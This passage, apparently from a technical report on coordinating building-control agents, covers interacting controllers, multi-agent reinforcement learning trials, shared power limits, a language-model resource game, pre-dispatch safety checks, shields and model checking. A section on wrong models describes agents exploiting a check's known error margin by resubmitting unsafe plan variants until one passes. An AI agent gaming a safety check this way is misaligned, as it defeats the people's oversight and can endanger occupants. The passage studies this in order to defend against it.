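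To find the four gains, an engineer changes one input slightly, waits, records both outputs and repeats the test with the other input. The results hold only near the test conditions, because a heating coil has less effect when its water is cooler.

### Getting the corrections to settle

The simplest remedy is to pair each input with the output it affects most. If the two units in the waiting area exchange sensors, ρ becomes 1/1.5, or 0.67, and λ becomes 3. The corrections now settle, but the error takes six rounds to fall below a tenth of its starting value, compared with two when ρ is 0.2.

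Separating the time scales also helps in some cases. Suppose agent 2 reacts quickly and always corrects in full, while agent 1 waits for it and then makes only a fraction *a* of the correction it calculates. Each round now multiplies the error by

*1 − a(1 − ρ)*

With ρ = −1.5 and *a* = 0.2, the factor is 0.5, so swings that would have grown now halve each time. But with ρ = 1.5 the factor is 1 + 0.5*a*, which is above 1 for any positive *a*, so slowing one agent down only delays the runaway. An engineer should therefore calculate ρ before tuning. The fast window and slow cooled floor that Chen and colleagues coordinated naturally responded at different speeds.

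Agents can also share forecasts. If agent 1 announces that it will add 3 kW at nine o'clock, agent 2 can cut its own heating in advance instead of waiting for its room to overheat. This removes the delay, but if the agents only take turns adjusting their plans to each other's, they will repeat the same rounds of correction in software. With ρ = 1.5, their plans will diverge too, unless they solve the two equations together.

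Agents also benefit from knowing future temperature setpoints. In the Boston simulation by Wang and colleagues, agents that knew only the current setpoint couldn't meet the temperature requirements. Agents that knew past setpoints did better but reacted late. Those that knew the next eight setpoints, covering two hours, had far fewer violations. But the occupants could adjust their own thermostats, so a real installation would have to predict those changes, and a bad prediction could make control worse.

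The last option is to give both inputs to one controller. For data centres, *Mechanical*, a page of design guidance, recommends a single ventilation unit, or a pair with one common control loop, to prevent humidifying and drying at the same time. One controller can solve both equations at once, even when ρ is 1.5. Control is still difficult when ρ is close to 1, because the two inputs then have almost the same effect. At ρ = 0.95, λ is 20, and a small error in the measured gains can produce a large error in the commands. The shared controller is also a single point of failure for both rooms.

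With more than two agents, checking each pair is not enough. If three rooms each have a heater that affects each of the other rooms 60% as much as its own, every pair has ρ = 0.36, which looks safe. But when all three heaters are 1 kW too high, each room gets the equivalent of 1.2 kW too much from its neighbours. If all three agents correct at the same moment, each heater ends up 1.2 kW too low, and the error grows by a fifth every round, whereas it dies out if the agents take turns.

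Even corrections that settle can waste energy. In the two-room example with ρ = 0.2, if room 1 needs to be 2 °C warmer while room 2 should not change, the agents settle at 2.5 kW of heating in room 1 and 1.25 kW of cooling in room 2. If room 2 could drift up by 1 °C, 2 kW of heating in room 1 would be enough, with no cooling. Neither agent would find this solution alone, because each has access only to its own target.

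### Training agents to take account of their neighbours

Multi-agent reinforcement learning can sometimes find such solutions. Each zone usually has its own policy, which chooses a command from readings in or near that zone. During training, a second network called the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the building's present state, and the training algorithm uses these estimates to adjust the policy towards higher reward. The critic isn't needed once training ends, so it can use information that the policy won't have in operation.

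| What the critic sees | Where it appears | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zones | 22 of the 34 earlier studies | Can learn any interaction between zones | Needs more data as the building grows |
| Its own zone | 12 of the 34 | Stays small | Can't tell that a neighbour is cooling |
| Nearby zones | Wang and colleagues' method | Size depends on the neighbourhood, not the building | Can miss links through a shared chiller |

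In the Syracuse building where Wang and colleagues ran their trial, a critic for all 18 zones would have had 126 inputs. Their critics had between 35 and 112 each, because each took inputs only from its own zone, the adjacent zones and the zones next to those. The reported reduction of "up to 72%" is for the zone with the fewest connections. For the best-connected zone it was only 11%, and in the six-zone Boston simulation each critic's inputs covered the whole floor. The method should cut inputs by much more in a building with hundreds of zones, but nobody has shown that yet.

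The team trained the agents on a model of the building learned from 21 months of data. The model's physical constraints ensure that heat flows from warm rooms to cool ones and that a room receives the heat its neighbour loses to it. In the Boston building, they also tried a version without these constraints. Its average errors were only moderately larger, from 0.45 to 1.26 °C compared with 0.31 to 1.18 °C, but in several zones it predicted that more cooling would make the room warmer, which is a gain with the wrong sign in the two-agent equations. Someone who judged the model by its average error alone could easily miss this and train agents that cool a cold room.

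### The 18-zone trial

Only one of the 34 earlier multi-agent studies went beyond simulation, so the Syracuse trial is a large part of the field evidence. The agents controlled radiant ceiling panels (warmed or cooled by water) on four floors. Every 15 minutes, each agent chose a heating load, which the software converted into a valve position. The ventilation system stayed under its usual control.

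The trial ran from 12 January to 22 February 2026 and alternated daily between the agents and the building's conventional controller. Wang and colleagues then grouped the results by outdoor temperature and sunlight and compared the two controllers within each group. A temperature violation is the distance outside the permitted range:

| Outdoor temperature | Sunlight (W/m²) | Baseline load (kW) | Saving with agents | Mean violation, baseline | Mean violation, agents |
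|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −17.5 to −12.5 °C | 0–400 | 584 | 44% | 0.38 °C | 0.81 °C |
| −12.5 to −7.5 °C | 0–400 | 622 | 50% | 0.40 °C | 0.82 °C |
| −12.5 to −7.5 °C | 400–800 | 554 | 35% | 0.39 °C | 0.86 °C |
| −7.5 to −2.5 °C | 0–400 | 508 | 37% | 0.41 °C | 0.73 °C |
| −7.5 to −2.5 °C | 400–800 | 573 | 52% | 0.40 °C | 0.88 °C |
| −2.5 to 2.5 °C | 0–400 | 670 | 70% | 0.80 °C | 0.71 °C |
| 2.5 to 7.5 °C | 0–400 | 281 | 52% | 0.55 °C | 0.88 °C |

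The top of the reported 35–70% savings range comes from one odd group, the days near freezing. On those days, the conventional controller used more heat than it did at −15 °C and comfort was at its worst, so something unusual probably happened. In the other six groups, the agents saved 35–52%, but their temperature violations were larger than the conventional controller's, in four cases more than twice as large. Part of the saving may therefore have come from underheating the rooms.

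Four zones had poor temperature control because their panels were badly installed. Excluding those zones, the mean temperature violation was 0.32 °C for the baseline and 0.49 °C for the agents, and the saving rose to 41–86%. Wang and colleagues call this a modest loss of comfort, which is fair for offices. The penalty for temperature violations in the agents' reward was adjustable, so an owner could raise it to regain some comfort by using more energy.

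Alternating controllers daily is better than comparing one month with another, but heat stored in the building carries over from one day to the next. Each day under the agents began in rooms that the conventional controller had warmed the day before. If the agents let the building cool, the conventional controller had to warm it up again. Both effects would exaggerate the savings, and grouping days by weather doesn't remove them. The savings also apply only to the panels' heating load, not the building's whole energy use.

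The trial did show useful cooperation. Without being programmed to do so, the agents on the third floor put more heat into a central zone and let it spread to the surrounding rooms, which is the kind of solution needed in the two-room example.

The same behaviour caused trouble near a faulty panel, where one zone stayed cold although its heating valve was fully open. The agents had learned that heat passes between floors, so they heated the two rooms above the cold zone until those rooms overheated. Wang and colleagues blame the hardware rather than the algorithm. The panel was the first cause, but a simple rule outside the agents' policies, such as "no more heat above 24 °C", would have limited the overheating.

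The safeguards were limited. The software kept valve commands between 0 and 100% and used each policy's average action instead of a random sample, but there was no automatic safety check and no backup controller. When communication or control failed, people switched the building back to the conventional controller. The analysis left those days out, so the figures cover only days on which the system worked.

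Most control failures happened because sensors lost power or their cloud connection, or because BACnet became congested when several processes tried to read or write at once. A building with agents from four vendors would probably make that congestion worse. It would also lack another advantage of the trial, where one team trained all 18 agents together. An office can tolerate an afternoon at 19 °C, but a learned policy for the clinic's isolation room would need a conventional controller ready to take over automatically.

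### When every agent sees the same spare power

The clinic's agents also share an electrical supply. Wang and colleagues suggest a higher-level agent for shared equipment such as a central chiller, but leave it to future work.

A common price signal can synchronise agents that have never exchanged a message. Suppose the clinic's electricity gets cheaper at ten in the evening, when its fixed load is 80 kW, and each agent starts then to minimise its own cost. The water heater adds 35 kW, the battery charger 50 kW, the ventilation agent 30 kW to cool the building before morning, and the robots' chargers 10 kW. The total is 205 kW, which exceeds the 200 kW limit.

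If the agents respond to a meter instead, they can overshoot repeatedly. Let *s* be the spare power and *n* the number of agents, and suppose each one changes its load by a fraction *a* of what it sees. The spare power after one round is

*s × (1 − na)*

If four agents each take a quarter of the spare power (*a* = ¼), they use exactly all of it. With *a* = ½, the system alternates between 50 kW of spare power and a 50 kW overload. If each agent tries to take all 50 kW, the overload is 150 kW. The right fraction depends on the number of agents, so adding one can overload a system that worked before. A fifth agent at *a* = ¼ would turn 50 kW of spare power into a 12.5 kW overload.

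### Language models competing for limited capacity

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, February 2026) tested whether language models could avoid this problem without communicating. It adapted the El Farol bar problem, in which people want to visit a bar only if it won't be crowded. In each round, three or four agents independently decided whether to request one unit of a resource with a capacity of one or two units. An agent scored a point if it requested a unit and total demand stayed within capacity, or if it held back and the others' requests exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point.

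The agents knew how many players there were, the capacity and the number of requests in the last five to ten rounds. They did not know that the other players were language models. Some prompts gave them a personality, such as optimistic or cautious. The study consisted of 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds each.

As a benchmark, Mori and Johnson calculated what the overload rate would be if each agent requested at random with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. With four agents and two units of capacity, that probability is 1/2. An overload occurs when three or four agents request, which happens in 5 of the 16 equally likely combinations, so the rate is 31.25%.

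| Agents | Four agents, two units: overload rate |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 31.25% (calculated) |
| Smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku) | 53.8% |
| Larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 72.5% |

Personality had an even larger effect. The next runs used three agents, one unit and the larger models, with the same personality for every agent:

| Agents | Three agents, one unit: overload rate |
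|---|---|
| All cautious | 25.0% |
| Random choice, probability one-third | 25.9% (calculated) |
| All contrarian | 70.0% |
| All told that patterns repeat | 81.0% |
| All optimistic | 89.0% |

The difference between the cautious agents and random choice is small enough to be chance. The other groups did far worse.

Mori and Johnson's main explanation is that similar models draw similar conclusions from the same history. If the bar was empty for two rounds, they all decide to go. For *N* agents that each request with probability *p*, and whose choices have a correlation of *c*, the variance of total demand is

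*Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)c]*

With four agents, a correlation of 0.5 multiplies the variance of total demand by 2.5. Average demand stays the same, but totals far above capacity become more common.

Correlation is probably not the main cause here, though. With three agents and one unit, every overload involves at least two requests. If the agents made an average of one request per round between them, they could overload the system in at most half the rounds, however correlated their requests were. Overload rates of 70 to 89% therefore mean that they requested too often. Three independent agents that each made a request in 80% of rounds would overload the system 89.6% of the time. The study's diversity measure is consistent with this, as it was close to its maximum in all these groups, but Mori and Johnson warn that it can be high even when agents behave almost identically.

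The scoring also encouraged the language models to make requests. They were told to maximise their points, and an agent that held back lost a point whenever the others stayed within capacity, whereas the random players aimed to match capacity. With four agents and two units, independent players who couldn't score better by changing strategy would each request in about 65% of rounds and cause an overload in about 57%. The smaller models were close to that and the larger ones were worse, but the comparison with random choice still exaggerates how badly the models reasoned.

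The claim that more capable models are less safe is also weak. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs varied personality and the method of adding randomness as well as model size, and they report no confidence intervals. Some figures are hard to reconcile. An overload rate of 72.5% with four agents and two units means the average agent took part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds, yet 19 of the 20 larger-model agents in the four-agent runs were in a behavioural group that averaged 21%.

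About a quarter of the 154 agents rarely made requests, and their longest wait averaged 73.5 rounds. Three agents obtained nothing in 100 rounds. Whatever the cause, such starvation matters because it could leave the clinic's hot water cold without setting off an overload alarm.

Random choice is a useful benchmark but would work poorly as a remedy, because it would still overload the supply in nearly a third of rounds and use exactly two units in only 37.5% of them. A fixed rota that gives the two units to each pair of agents in turn would never overload the supply or waste a unit, and every agent would wait at most one round. Small random delays still help where many devices restart after a power cut or respond to the same price, because they spread the load. For the clinic's 200 kW limit, the energy agent should allocate power in fixed shares or by rota, and a separate check should enforce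 the limit on the sum of all requests.

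## Checking combined actions before equipment moves

Agents that each check the meter can still exceed the clinic's 200 kW limit together, as in the earlier race between the ventilation and energy agents. Suppose the clinic is drawing 80 kW and, within one second, three agents each decide to add 50 kW, one for cooling, one for the battery charger and one for a steriliser. Each sees that its 50 kW fits within the spare 120 kW and goes ahead, so the clinic draws 230 kW.

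Moving the comparison into one central program doesn't solve the problem if that program only reads the meter. The reading stays at 80 kW until the equipment starts, so the program would approve all three requests. It has to reserve capacity as it approves each one:

| Request | Free before | Decision | Free afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling, 50 kW | 120 kW | Approve | 70 kW |
| Battery charger, 50 kW | 70 kW | Approve | 20 kW |
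| Steriliser, 50 kW | 20 kW | Refuse | 20 kW |

The comparison and the reservation must form a single step that no other request can interrupt. Otherwise two requests could both find the same 70 kW free. If *B* is the highest load that no agent controls, *R* the sum of all reservations and *r* the new request, the program approves only if

*B + R + r ≤ 200 kW*

Each reservation should cover the equipment's highest power draw, including any surge when a motor starts. The program should release the reservation only when the equipment confirms that it has stopped, because a charger may keep running after its time is up. The meter is still useful as a cross-check, because a reading above *B + R* means something is drawing power without a reservation.

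For electrical power, the pre-dispatch check only has to add up the requests. It also needs a model of the building to predict whether a room will overheat or a fan will push against a closed damper. It then has to test each new command together with the commands already in force, in the order the devices will move.

### A refused plan in an imaginary office

Ghoroghi works through such a check for an office building on a summer afternoon. The example is hypothetical, and all its times and temperatures are assumptions.

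| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:20:00 | The grid agent offers payment for a 120 kW cut in demand from 14:00 to 16:00 and wants a commitment within 60 seconds |
| 13:20:15 | The building operator's agent proposes to raise the chilled-water setpoint by 3 °C, which would cut 150 kW |
| 13:20:19 | The check refuses the plan |
| 13:20:47 | The check has accepted a revised plan, which cools the building in advance from 13:30, raises the setpoint by only 2 °C and cuts 120 kW |

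The first plan cut more than the grid agent had asked for because the payment rises with the reduction. The check predicts room temperatures with a simplified thermal model, since a full simulation would take too long. The model has a declared error of 1 °C either way, at 95% confidence, and the check adds this margin before it compares the result with an absolute ceiling of 28 °C:

| Plan | Predicted peak | Peak with margin | Decision |
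|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27.5 °C | 28.5 °C | Refuse |
| Revised | 26.9 °C | 27.9 °C | Accept |

The ordinary comfort limit is 26 °C, which the tenants' agent may relax to 27 °C for a paid event. The check compares this limit with the predicted temperature without the margin, so rooms could exceed 27 °C under the accepted plan. That is reasonable for a limit the tenants can trade for money. The ceiling gets a stricter test because it protects people who took no part in the deal, including those especially vulnerable to heat.

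The outcome depends heavily on the 1 °C margin, and Ghoroghi concedes that real margins over several hours are often larger. With a margin of 1.2 °C, the revised plan would reach 28.1 °C and fail. With 1.5 °C, only plans with a predicted peak of 26.5 °C or less would pass, so half of the tenants' extra degree would be unusable.

Ghoroghi's claim that the check completely prevents the overheated hour is too strong, because the margin has only 95% confidence. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution, a room with a predicted peak of 26.9 °C has about a 1.6% chance of exceeding 28 °C. Over 20 similar, independent events, the chance of exceeding that limit at least once is about 27%.

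The example also handles only one plan at a time. Cooling the building in advance adds electrical load from 13:30. The plan passes a check on peak power, but Ghoroghi describes no step that reserves the power for it, so another agent could claim the same kilowatts a few seconds later. A real system would need both the thermal model and the table of reservations.

### Blocking, auditing and appeal

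In Ghoroghi's design, the check blocks only commands that would break the temperature ceiling, the chiller's operating limits or the limit on peak power. These rules justify blocking a command because breaking them does immediate harm, the people affected can't renegotiate, and the check can test the rules within seconds.

The system checks emissions against the building's carbon allowance after equipment moves, using metered data, because a single event adds little carbon and forecasts of the grid's emissions are less certain than the thermal model. An agent that keeps exceeding the allowance loses reputation and may eventually lose access to the building.

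For the clinic, the choice depends mainly on whether anyone can repair the damage. An audit is enough for an agent that uses too much cheap-rate electricity, but it would be useless for the isolation room because a report the next morning can't undo an infection.

An agent whose plan is refused can revise it, as the operator's agent did, because the refusal lists the broken rules, the margin and which rule decided the case. If the agent believes the check is wrong, it can appeal to an independent body, where people examine the check's calibration record. Ghoroghi proposes compensation for refusals caused by errors in the check, such as those from a drifting sensor.

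The appeal is too slow to save a deal that needs an answer within 60 seconds. It mainly helps correct the check for future deals, which requires a log of both plans, the model's version, the margin and the temperatures that followed. The same log can also be used to find wrong approvals, which nobody has a commercial reason to appeal.

### Shields for learning agents

Researchers in reinforcement learning use a similar device called a shield, a program that monitors agents and removes or replaces any action that could lead to an unsafe state. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, extended the method from one agent to several. Their shield works in three stages:

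1. The engineer writes the safety property and a coarse model of how joint actions change the system's state.
2. Before training starts, software treats the problem as a game against the environment. It finds every state from which the agents can stay safe, whatever the environment does within the model.
3. While the agents run, the shield passes any joint action that keeps the system within those states. Otherwise it substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few agents' choices as possible.

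The second stage lets the shield act before a collision becomes unavoidable. A robot that needs 1 m to stop will hit a door 0.9 m away whatever command it receives, so the shield has to slow it earlier.

A central shield covers all the agents, so its size grows exponentially with their number. On its grid maps, the team could not build central shields for more than two agents. It instead used local shields, each responsible for a block of three by three squares. An agent needs approval from both shields to cross into another block and otherwise stays where it is.

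The team first trained two agents to reach targets on four maps. Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions:

| Map | Average steps, no shield | Central shield | Local shields | Average collisions, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| Pentagon | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 | 0.2 |
| MIT | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 0.9 |
| SUNY | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 0.3 |

Agents with local shields took 4 to 17% more steps than agents with the central shield, partly because of delays at the borders. Shielded agents often made shorter journeys than unshielded ones, perhaps because removing collisions made training more stable. In two larger tests, four agents without shields collided about 207 times in the first and 14,419 times in the second over 20,000 training episodes. Agents with local shields never collided, although the unshielded agents earned more reward in the second test.

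ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also tried raising the penalty for collisions. With the most basic learning method, this didn't reliably eliminate collisions, and on two maps the agents stopped trying to reach their targets.

All these tests were simulations. The zeros follow from how the shields work, as long as the coarse model describes every possible move correctly. The experiments are good evidence that agents can still learn their tasks with a shield in place, but they don't show how often real robots with slipping wheels would collide.

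### Local shields and missing commitments

A local shield often has to refuse a safe action because it can't rely on what happens elsewhere. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a shield that stops one agent on the assumption that another won't leave its block. To avoid this, they merge the shields of agents that come close to each other and split them again afterwards.

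Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how much independent local shields can lose. In the clinic, their example could involve a water heater and a battery charger that each need 50 kW when only 80 kW is free:

| Heater | Charger | Total | Central shield | Independent local shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
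| Off | Off | 0 kW | Allows | Allow |
| On | Off | 50 kW | Allows | Forbid |
| Off | On | 50 kW | Allows | Forbid |
| On | On | 100 kW | Forbids | Forbid |

The heater and the charger each have a shield that must keep the device off in case the other one starts, so neither device ever gets power, although 80 kW is free.

The solution is a contract that gives each agent a commitment. For example, if the charger is committed to staying off, the heater's shield can let the heater run. Before training, software certifies a contract by checking that its commitments together imply the overall safety property and that every agent always has a permitted action that keeps its commitment. A learning program then chooses among the certified contracts based on the team's reward.

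*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses a different method, which arranges the agents in an order and lets each rely only on those before it. This works for a line of cars in which each follows the one ahead, but not for agents that have to rely on each other.

Adalat and colleagues tested contracts in six simulated tasks. In one task, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third goes through. The third agent must always have a way back until it reaches its goal. Since either holder might walk away, an independent local shield keeps the third agent out of the doorways. A contract that commits the holders to stay on their plates lets the third agent cross.

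In a simulated warehouse, a robot carrying goods and an empty robot in its way had to make compatible moves at the same time. Neither had a move that was safe whatever the other did, so a shield that checked each robot independently could leave one with no permitted action. In three of the six tasks, independent local shields couldn't be derived from the safety property. Where such shields worked, agents using contracts earned more reward than those using independent shields, and came close to the results of a centrally controlled team.

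The tests were small, with two or three learning agents and three runs of each setting. Finding contracts also took a long search. For a line of cars, the software considered 12,001 candidates and certified 22. The guarantee requires an exact model, and contracts can change only between training episodes. A clinic doesn't run in episodes that reset, so it would need a safe way to switch contracts while the equipment runs.

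A contract can also keep people safe but block progress. The door holders' commitment lasts until the third agent reaches its goal. If a robot broke down on the far side of the clinic's isolation room, a similar commitment would keep the door open indefinitely.

Claims that shields avoid deadlock need careful reading for the same reason. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) argue that a shield for a single agent can't deadlock because it always leaves at least one action. But if that action is "stay", two robots can face each other forever without breaking any safety rule. The engineer can define this standoff as an unsafe state. Adalat and colleagues did so in a railway task with two trains on a single track, using the safety property that no train ever becomes deadlocked.

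Shields are also harder to use when information is incomplete. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes an attempt to build shields for agents that each observe only part of their surroundings, and reports that simulated agents reached a high share of their targets without collisions. Preparing for every state in advance also takes a lot of computation. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) describes a shield that computes safety during operation, but this shield has to allow for every move the other agents could make before the next decision.

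### OpenKedge and conflicting intentions

*OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a software design that doesn't depend on how the agents learn or plan. An agent proposes a result instead of sending a command. The software compares this proposal with the current state of the system, written policies and other proposals. If it approves the proposal, it issues a short-lived credential that works much like HearthNet's leases.

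Two proposals conflict if they require incompatible results for the same resource. The software then compares the agents' authority and past reliability and rejects proposals that are too old. It refers exact ties to a person. Under one sample policy, an agent cannot change a business's opening status within an hour of the owner changing it, unless the agent's reliability score is at least 0.8.

He and Yu tested the design on simulated conflicts and cloud-computing tasks, not on building equipment. When a person marked a business as open and an agent marked it as closed, the software used the person's status. It also stopped one agent from deleting a server that other programs still needed, and another from reducing capacity during heavy traffic. In a run with 10,000 proposals, the policy check took 11 milliseconds on average, and repeated runs gave identical results.

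The speed is encouraging for simple rules, but the test didn't include a thermal model or a moving machine. OpenKedge also doesn't treat proposals for separate resources as conflicting, which is a problem in buildings. It would approve the three 50 kW loads if the engineer had listed the equipment as three resources and forgotten the supply they share. He and Yu acknowledge that people need foresight to write the policies. The interaction graph is a good place to look for missing entries.

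He and Yu also claim that OpenKedge never starves a valid request, but their statement covers only requests with the highest priority and no conflicts, and it assumes fair execution. A low-priority request could still be passed over every time.

### Wrong models and agents that exploit them

Any check that predicts physical effects can be wrong, for example because someone left a window open or a sensor has drifted. Declaring the expected error makes this uncertainty visible. Ghoroghi's check recalculates its error margin every week from the differences between its predictions and the measured temperatures. A margin based on ordinary weeks may still be too small for a heatwave, so the engineer should test it separately for unusual conditions.

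Agents can make the errors worse by searching for them. Ghoroghi warns that agents may exploit a check whose error limits they know. The operator's agent earns more for larger cuts, so it benefits from finding plans whose heating effect the model underestimates, even if it doesn't intend to deceive. If the check wrongly passes 1% of unsafe plans and its errors are independent, an agent that keeps submitting unsafe variations until one passes has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts.

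Hiding the margin would make refusals harder to correct and appeals harder to judge. It is better to limit the number of attempts, log them all and compare the resulting temperatures with the predictions. If temperatures under accepted plans exceed the predictions more often than the margin allows, the engineer should widen the margin or stop accepting that kind of plan.

The clinic also needs simple interlocks below the check, which are local devices that stop equipment when a measured value passes a fixed limit. A thermostat can cut off a heater at 28 °C, a pressure switch can stop a fan before a duct splits, and a relay can disconnect the battery charger when the total load gets too high. These devices respond to actual conditions, regardless of what the model predicted. For robots, collision avoidance such as a control barrier function does the same job. An interlock still needs a working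 sensor, preferably separate from the one the check uses, because drift in a shared sensor could cause errors in both.

### When the check is slow, absent or too strict

Ghoroghi's check takes four seconds to reject the first plan. At that speed, it could answer 15 plans within a minute if it handled them one at a time. If 20 agents responded to the same grid offer, the last would wait 80 seconds and miss the deadline. Several computers could run predictions at once, but each prediction would be based on the plans approved when it started. Before approving a plan, the check would have to see whether anything relevant had changed and, if so, repeat the prediction.

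Ghoroghi's rule that every command must pass the check before reaching an actuator can't apply to fire alarms. The clinic's fire panel must release doors and control smoke without waiting for a thermal model. The check should receive the alarm, cancel any plans that conflict with it and recalculate the available capacity. Ordinary commands that pass the check still enter each device's priority array, where the fire system's commands have higher priority.

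The check can also crash or lose its connection. A regular signal lets local controllers detect this, and each piece of equipment then needs its own safe state:

| Equipment | When the check stops responding |
|---|---|
| Isolation-room fans | A conventional controller maintains the low pressure |
| Water heater and battery charger | Switch off |
| Robots | Finish the movement in progress if the way is clear, then wait in a bay |
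| Escape doors and smoke control | Work as before, because they never depended on the check |

Refusing a plan is safe in the office example because it leaves the building as it was, but in the clinic it can be dangerous. Suppose the load is 195 kW and the isolation room is losing its low pressure. The extract fan needs another 10 kW to restore it, but the total would be 205 kW, so the check refuses. The check could first switch off the water heater, confirm that the load has fallen and then approve the fan. Permanently reserving 10 kW for the fan is simpler and faster, but it leaves 5% of the supply unused most of the time.

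Strict limits on risk can have the same effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) describes a shield that blocks actions according to their probability of causing harm, and acknowledges that it may become too restrictive. The shield's threshold is relative to the safest available action, so that action is always allowed. The clinic's check should work similarly when every option carries some risk, because a fixed limit could block them all.

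Checking commands one by one can also create a deadlock. On a freezing day, the check may block the supply fan from starting because the outdoor-air damper is closed, and block the damper from opening because cold air could freeze the coil while the fan is off. Both decisions are correct, but the room gets no fresh air. The ventilation agent should submit a single plan that starts the hot water, opens the damper and then starts the fan, with a limit on the time between steps. The check can then approve the whole sequence, and a local temperature switch can close the damper if the fan fails to start.

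## Verifying and testing coordinated behaviour before use

A pre-dispatch check can enforce only the rules engineers have written, and two correct rules can still conflict, as with the fan and the damper. Engineers can find many such faults before the agents run by writing down exactly what the building must do, then having software search for a sequence of events that breaks a requirement.

### Requirements that software can check

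Temporal logic is a notation for statements about sequences of states. G means "at every moment from now on", F means "now or at some later moment", and the arrow means "if … then". Two of the clinic's requirements look like this:

| In words | In temporal logic |
|---|---|
| An exit door is never locked during a fire alarm | *G(alarm → not locked)* |
| The lift eventually serves every request | *G(request → F served)* |

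The first is a safety property and the second a progress property. Writing them as formulas exposes gaps in the wording. A lock takes a moment to release, so every real door would violate the first formula at the instant the alarm starts, and the engineer has to allow a delay of, say, two seconds. "Locked" should mean that a sensor on the lock shows that a person inside can't get out, regardless of the last command. "Alarm" has to include the time after the smoke clears and before the panel is reset.

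The second formula has a different gap. If robots A and B both request the lift and it serves only A, "served" becomes true, which satisfies the formula for both requests. Each robot therefore needs its own formula, such as *G(request by B → F B served)* for B.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies the same trigger-and-response form to language-model agents while they run. Its monitor can report a requirement as "active", which may mean a response is still due. Without a deadline, a lost lift request could stay "active" for ever.

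### Searching every order of events

A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach. If a requirement fails, it returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to the failure.

A small model of the clinic could contain two robots, the lift and the fire alarm. Each robot is idle, waiting or in the lift. The alarm is on or off, and the reservation software either has or hasn't recorded a request from each robot. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations, of which the following rules can produce only 23:

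- While the alarm is off, an idle robot may request the lift. The software records the request and the robot waits.
- While the alarm is off and the lift is empty, any robot with a recorded request may enter. The software then deletes the request.
- A robot in the lift may leave at any time.
- When an alarm starts, the software deletes all requests, because the lift is about to go to the ground floor.

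The model passes the check that two robots are never in the lift together. It fails the progress requirement for robot B:

| Step | Event | Robot A | Robot B | Recorded requests | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A requests the lift | Waiting | Idle | A | Off |
| 2 | A enters | In lift | Idle | None | Off |
| 3 | B requests the lift | In lift | Waiting | B | Off |
| 4 | The alarm starts | In lift | Waiting | None | On |
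| 5 | A leaves | Idle | Waiting | None | On |
| 6 | Staff reset the alarm | Idle | Waiting | None | Off |
| 7 | A requests the lift, rides and leaves, again and again | Varies | Waiting | Never B | Off |

B waits for an answer to a request that no longer exists. This is starvation, not deadlock, because A keeps working. A search for deadlocks would therefore miss it, and separate tests of the lift and the alarm probably would too.

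Suppose the engineer makes the software keep its requests through an alarm and runs the checker again. In the next counterexample, A gets into the lift every time, because no rule puts older requests first. Once the engineer adds such a rule, the checker returns a run in which the alarm never ends, and another in which A never leaves the lift. The first is correct behaviour, since the lift shouldn't serve robots during a fire. The engineer therefore adds assumptions that every alarm ends, that the lift then runs long enough for a robot to enter, and that robots always leave the lift. The proof holds only if these assumptions do. A robot with a flat battery violates the last one, so the clinic needs a recovery procedure for that case.

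### How the number of cases grows

Ten agents with six states each have about 60 million (6¹⁰) possible combinations of states. If each agent also has a timer that counts 60 seconds, the number rises to about 3.7 × 10²⁵. The rules make many combinations unreachable, but engineers still have to leave out detail to keep the search manageable, and leaving out the wrong detail can hide a collision.

Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, checked five rule-based robots whose paths crossed on a map of 50 by 50 cells. They compared the checker's verdicts with five simulation runs of the robots' software in each setting:

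| Robot settings | Model checker | Simulation runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Varied speeds (three settings) | No violation | 15 of 15 |
| All at 0.9 m/s, slower sensor | Collision | 2 of 5 |
| All at 0.5 m/s, equal waiting times | Collision | 3 of 5 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 m/s, slower sensor | Collision | 0 of 5 |

An engineer who simulated the third setting only once would have had a better than even chance of seeing it pass. The checker found the collision because it tried every order in which the robots could act. Its counterexamples are also specific enough to help with debugging. One lists the sensor messages about 9.8 seconds into the run, then the movement of robot 5 that caused the collision.

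The model represents continuous movement as steps between cells 0.255 m wide. This is valid only if a robot takes longer than two sensor scans to cross a cell. With a scan every 0.1 seconds, robots must move slower than 0.255 / 0.2 = 1.275 m/s. They must also stop more than one cell from an obstacle, and the cells must be small enough for the model to detect every overlap of the robots' outlines. These conditions keep the model faithful to the software but don't make the robots safe. The setting with equal speeds of 0.5 m/s met the speed and stopping conditions and still produced collisions.

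The match between the checker and the simulations is encouraging, but the "real system" in the comparison was a simulation, so the comparison did not test how physical robots behave when they slip, lose a message or meet a visitor. Trinh and colleagues wrote both the model and the robot software by hand and used spot checks to confirm that the two matched. Scale was also a problem, as a test with ten robots produced 434,615 states, and longer paths or more robots exhausted the laptop's 16 GB of memory.

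### What model checking found in smart-home apps

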